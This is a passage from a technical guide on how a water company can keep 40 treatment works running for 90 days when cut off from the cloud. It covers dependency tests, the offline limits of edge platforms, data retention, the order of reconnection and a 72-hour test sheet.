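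The company can scan each disk twice, first on an up-to-date computer outside the works and then inside. It should also accept only signed files. A signature check does not depend on recognising the latest malware, so it is as effective on day 90 as on day 1.

An outward data diode can preserve some visibility, but the agencies warn that a badly installed one can harm operations, so the company should have its diodes working long before it needs them.

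Isolation also means that staff have to do automated office work by hand. If the works normally orders chlorine through a program that reads the tank level, somebody has to read the gauge and telephone the supplier. Other utilities may be doing the same, and the agencies expect operators to compete for fuel, chemicals and repair staff in a crisis. A plan to run for 90 days without a network therefore has to cover deliveries for that whole period.

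### Confidence and tests

Few operators have shown that they can run without their central control systems. The training organisation SANS asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% partially, and 40% did not know.

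Senior security executives were much more confident. All who answered a separate SANS survey expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office systems. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not give the number of executives who replied. Seven security vendors sponsored the executive survey, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

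The 15% is also a poor estimate of how many plants could keep running without the cloud, because SANS asked about losing central control of the plant itself, which is far more drastic. A works that loses only its outside links keeps its controllers and screens. The water company can run only three works by hand, so it would have to rely on those controllers to meet a three-month target.

Operators should worry most about the answer "did not know", because a test can settle it. Only 29% of the practitioners' organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Among organisations that test yearly and include their control systems in continuity planning, 46% think they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. The recovery times are estimates, and well-run companies may be more likely to test,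 so the gap does not prove that testing speeds recovery.

The people who would run the plant are often missing from the exercises. Executives told SANS that they require office IT security staff in 83% of their exercises, but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%. In the practitioners' survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. The water company should therefore run some tests while its most experienced operator is on holiday.

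### Hidden dependencies

The July guide lists services that plants often share with office networks. Crowell & Moring add licence servers to the list, which CISA wants operators to look for in their recovery procedures. The table shows what can happen when a plant loses each service.

| Service | What can happen without it | How to expose the dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Operators cannot open their control screens | Restart a screen, then have somebody sign in who has never used it |
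| Name lookup | Programs cannot turn a name such as "historian" into a network address | Restart the machines, which clears most remembered addresses |
| Address assignment | Machines drop off the network when their temporary addresses expire | Let one address expire during the test |
| Time | Clocks drift apart, and machines may reject valid messages | Set a spare computer five minutes wrong and see whether anything on site corrects it |
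| Certificates | Machines stop trusting each other on the expiry date | Set the clocks of a spare system 90 days ahead |
| Licences | A program stops or loses features | Do the same with the licence server out of reach |
| Shared storage | Screens or controllers cannot load their files | Disconnect the storage, then restart |
| Shared computers | Plant programs stop when somebody shuts down an office server | Shut down the office servers during the test |
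| Backup power | Nobody can start the generator if its controls are on the office network | Start it during the test |

Restarting matters because an operator screen may keep working for days after the server has gone, using the sign-in and addresses it stored earlier. If a power cut then restarts the screen, it has to request both again.

A live test is less likely to catch slow timers. Suppose a plant runs a 72-hour test and one of its programs contacts a licence server every 30 days. If the test starts at a random point in that cycle, the chance that the check falls within it is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. For a certificate that needs renewal every 60 days, the chance is 5%. Both would come due during a 90-day isolation. The company therefore also needs to test the spare system with its clocks set ahead.

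A licence may forbid the isolation test. TechInformed reports that CISA has asked suppliers to identify contract and licence terms, tied to server connections, that could stop operators from rehearsing for an emergency. Before signing, the water company should settle whether it can run the test.

Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 began when a fault in an automatic system left the address record for one of its database services empty in the Northern Virginia region. Programs could no longer find the database, and other Amazon services that relied on it failed too. Amazon corrected the record within about three hours, but some services took until the afternoon to recover. Some owners of internet-connected beds could not control the heating. The outage is a good warning that buyers may not know which data centre a product needs, though it is not evidence about water plants.

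Testing one works at a time can also give a false pass. Suppose works 3 gets its time from works 7, which gets it from the internet. If the company cuts only the internet link at works 3, the clocks there stay correct, but if it cuts the links at both works, both lose their time source. This is why the joint guide recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together. The company should start with one works, then three, the most it can run by hand if something goes wrong, before isolating all 40. The first test of all 40 could last an hour.

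### Offline limits of edge platforms

If the learned chlorine controller runs on a platform managed from the cloud, the platform has limits of its own. These are the documented ones for several products from Google and Microsoft:

| Product | How long it runs offline | Important condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud connected | Up to 7 days | By default, a machine that restarts cannot rejoin until the link returns |
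| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | No connection needed | A separate product, built for permanent disconnection |
| Azure IoT Operations | At most 72 hours | Service may degrade during that time |
| Azure IoT Edge | Indefinitely, after one synchronisation | Stored messages expire after two hours by default |

The three-month target is almost 13 times Google's seven-day limit and 30 times Microsoft's 72 hours. According to Google's *Survivability mode*, a restarted machine cannot refresh its authentication key without the cloud. Customers can allow offline restarts for up to seven days, but the setting is off by default. So a plant that lost its link and then had a brief power cut could lose its learned controller on the first day.

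Even the shorter offline limits have had exceptions. Microsoft's *Known issues* page for a preview version of Azure IoT Operations described a data flow that might stop after 24 to 72 hours offline, when its access token failed. Someone then had to restart it by hand. An hour-long test would miss this kind of fault.

Microsoft said IoT Edge could run disconnected indefinitely in the post that introduced the feature as a preview, so a buyer should confirm this for the current version. Microsoft also offers disconnected operation for Azure Local, with a local control plane and offline update packages.

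These limits need not affect the pressure loop or surge protection, which run on their own controllers. But on a platform limited to 72 hours, the fallback controller might have to dose chlorine for 87 of the 90 days. The company can choose a product designed for long disconnection, or run its model as an ordinary program on an industrial PC without cloud management, which is simpler for a model this small.

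### Storing 90 days of data

Each works exports only 200 readings a minute, but its own historian may record far more, because pump vibration and pressure surges change quickly. Suppose it stores 2,000 readings a second at 16 bytes each:

- 2,000 × 16 bytes × 86,400 seconds = about 2.8 GB a day
- 2.8 GB × 90 days = about 249 GB, before rounding the daily figure

An ordinary disk can hold that. Sending it over a 10-megabit-per-second link takes about 2.3 days, or 2.4 if the works is also sending new readings. Over the cheap serial cable that is enough for daily exports, it would take 250 days, so somebody should carry a copy of the disk instead.

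The export is much smaller. At 200 readings a minute, 90 days of data come to 415 megabytes, which a 10-megabit link carries in under six minutes. The company should send the export first, since it contains what the cloud needs for training, and transfer the full record only if investigators want it.

The platform's default settings may discard most of the data. Microsoft advises customers whose devices go offline for long periods to extend the two-hour expiry on IoT Edge and add disk space. Google's connected product keeps only four hours of logs from customers' own programs to synchronise later. If the learned controller's rejected doses are in those logs, nobody will be able to study them after a long outage, so the works should write them to its own historian.

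It also needs a rule for a full disk. Dosing must continue, and the historian can replace old high-speed readings with one-minute averages while keeping every alarm and every change of controller. Deleting the oldest data would be a mistake, because data from the first hours may show how an intruder got in.

### The order of reconnection

Reconnecting can be more dangerous than staying isolated. The works has missed patches, and an intruder may be waiting at either end. Google's connected product continually tries to reconnect by itself, so the link could come back before anybody has checked it. The water company should isolate each works with a physical break that only a person on site can close, and reconnect in this order:

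1. **Inspect.** Staff compare the controllers' programs and settings with known-good offline copies and look for modems or cables that somebody added during the isolation. The team outside checks that the cloud account is clean. If the controllers do not match, the company rebuilds them first.
2. **Patch.** Technicians bring signed updates on a disk, start with the gateway and renew expired certificates.
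3. **Restore outward data.** Head office can now see the works, while nothing can yet come back in.
4. **Compare versions.** Staff check the model, dose limits, alarm limits and clocks against the central records. Suppose operators raised the low-chlorine alarm from 0.3 to 0.4 mg/l during the isolation. If configuration sync started first, the central console could put the old limit back without anybody noticing.
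5. **Accept new models and schedules.** A new model still goes through all the usual release steps, even if the works is two versions behind.

Before the fifth step, staff delete every queued command. After 90 days, the queue could hold 2,160 old pumping schedules. If the works carried them out at one a second, it would switch its pumps back and forth for 36 minutes. The expiry times should prevent this, but clearing the queue also protects a works whose clock is wrong.

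The company should reconnect one works and watch it for several days before reconnecting the others. If the inspection missed an intruder, the other 39 will still be isolated.

### A test sheet for one works

The sheet below is for a 72-hour test on weekdays, starting with a full reservoir and a hand-dosing crew on site. The thresholds are invented. If chlorine at the outlet falls below 0.3 mg/l or the reservoir drops below 35% full, the crew ends the test and takes over. The works must pass every line to pass the test.

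| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug every outside link, including modems | No connection attempt succeeds in either direction | Any attempt succeeds |
| Run all four functions for 72 hours | Chlorine stays at or above 0.3 mg/l, the reservoir at or above 35%, and pressure within its limits | Any limit broken |
| Trigger surge protection under supervision | It acts within 100 milliseconds | It acts late or needs another system |
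| Cut and restore power to every computer | Control resumes within 10 minutes and all operators can sign in | Anything waits for an outside server |
| Set a spare system's clocks 90 days ahead | All programs keep running | A certificate or licence stops one |
| Switch off the learned controller | The fallback sets the next dose | Dosing stops or the dose jumps |
| Dose by hand for one night shift, without the senior operator | Every hand test is acceptable | The crew has to telephone for help |
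| Rebuild a spare controller from the offline backup | It runs correctly within four hours | A file, password or licence is missing |
| Check the historian | No gaps, and room for 90 days | Missing data or too little space |
| Before reconnecting, queue an expired schedule and an outdated model | The works rejects both | It accepts either one |
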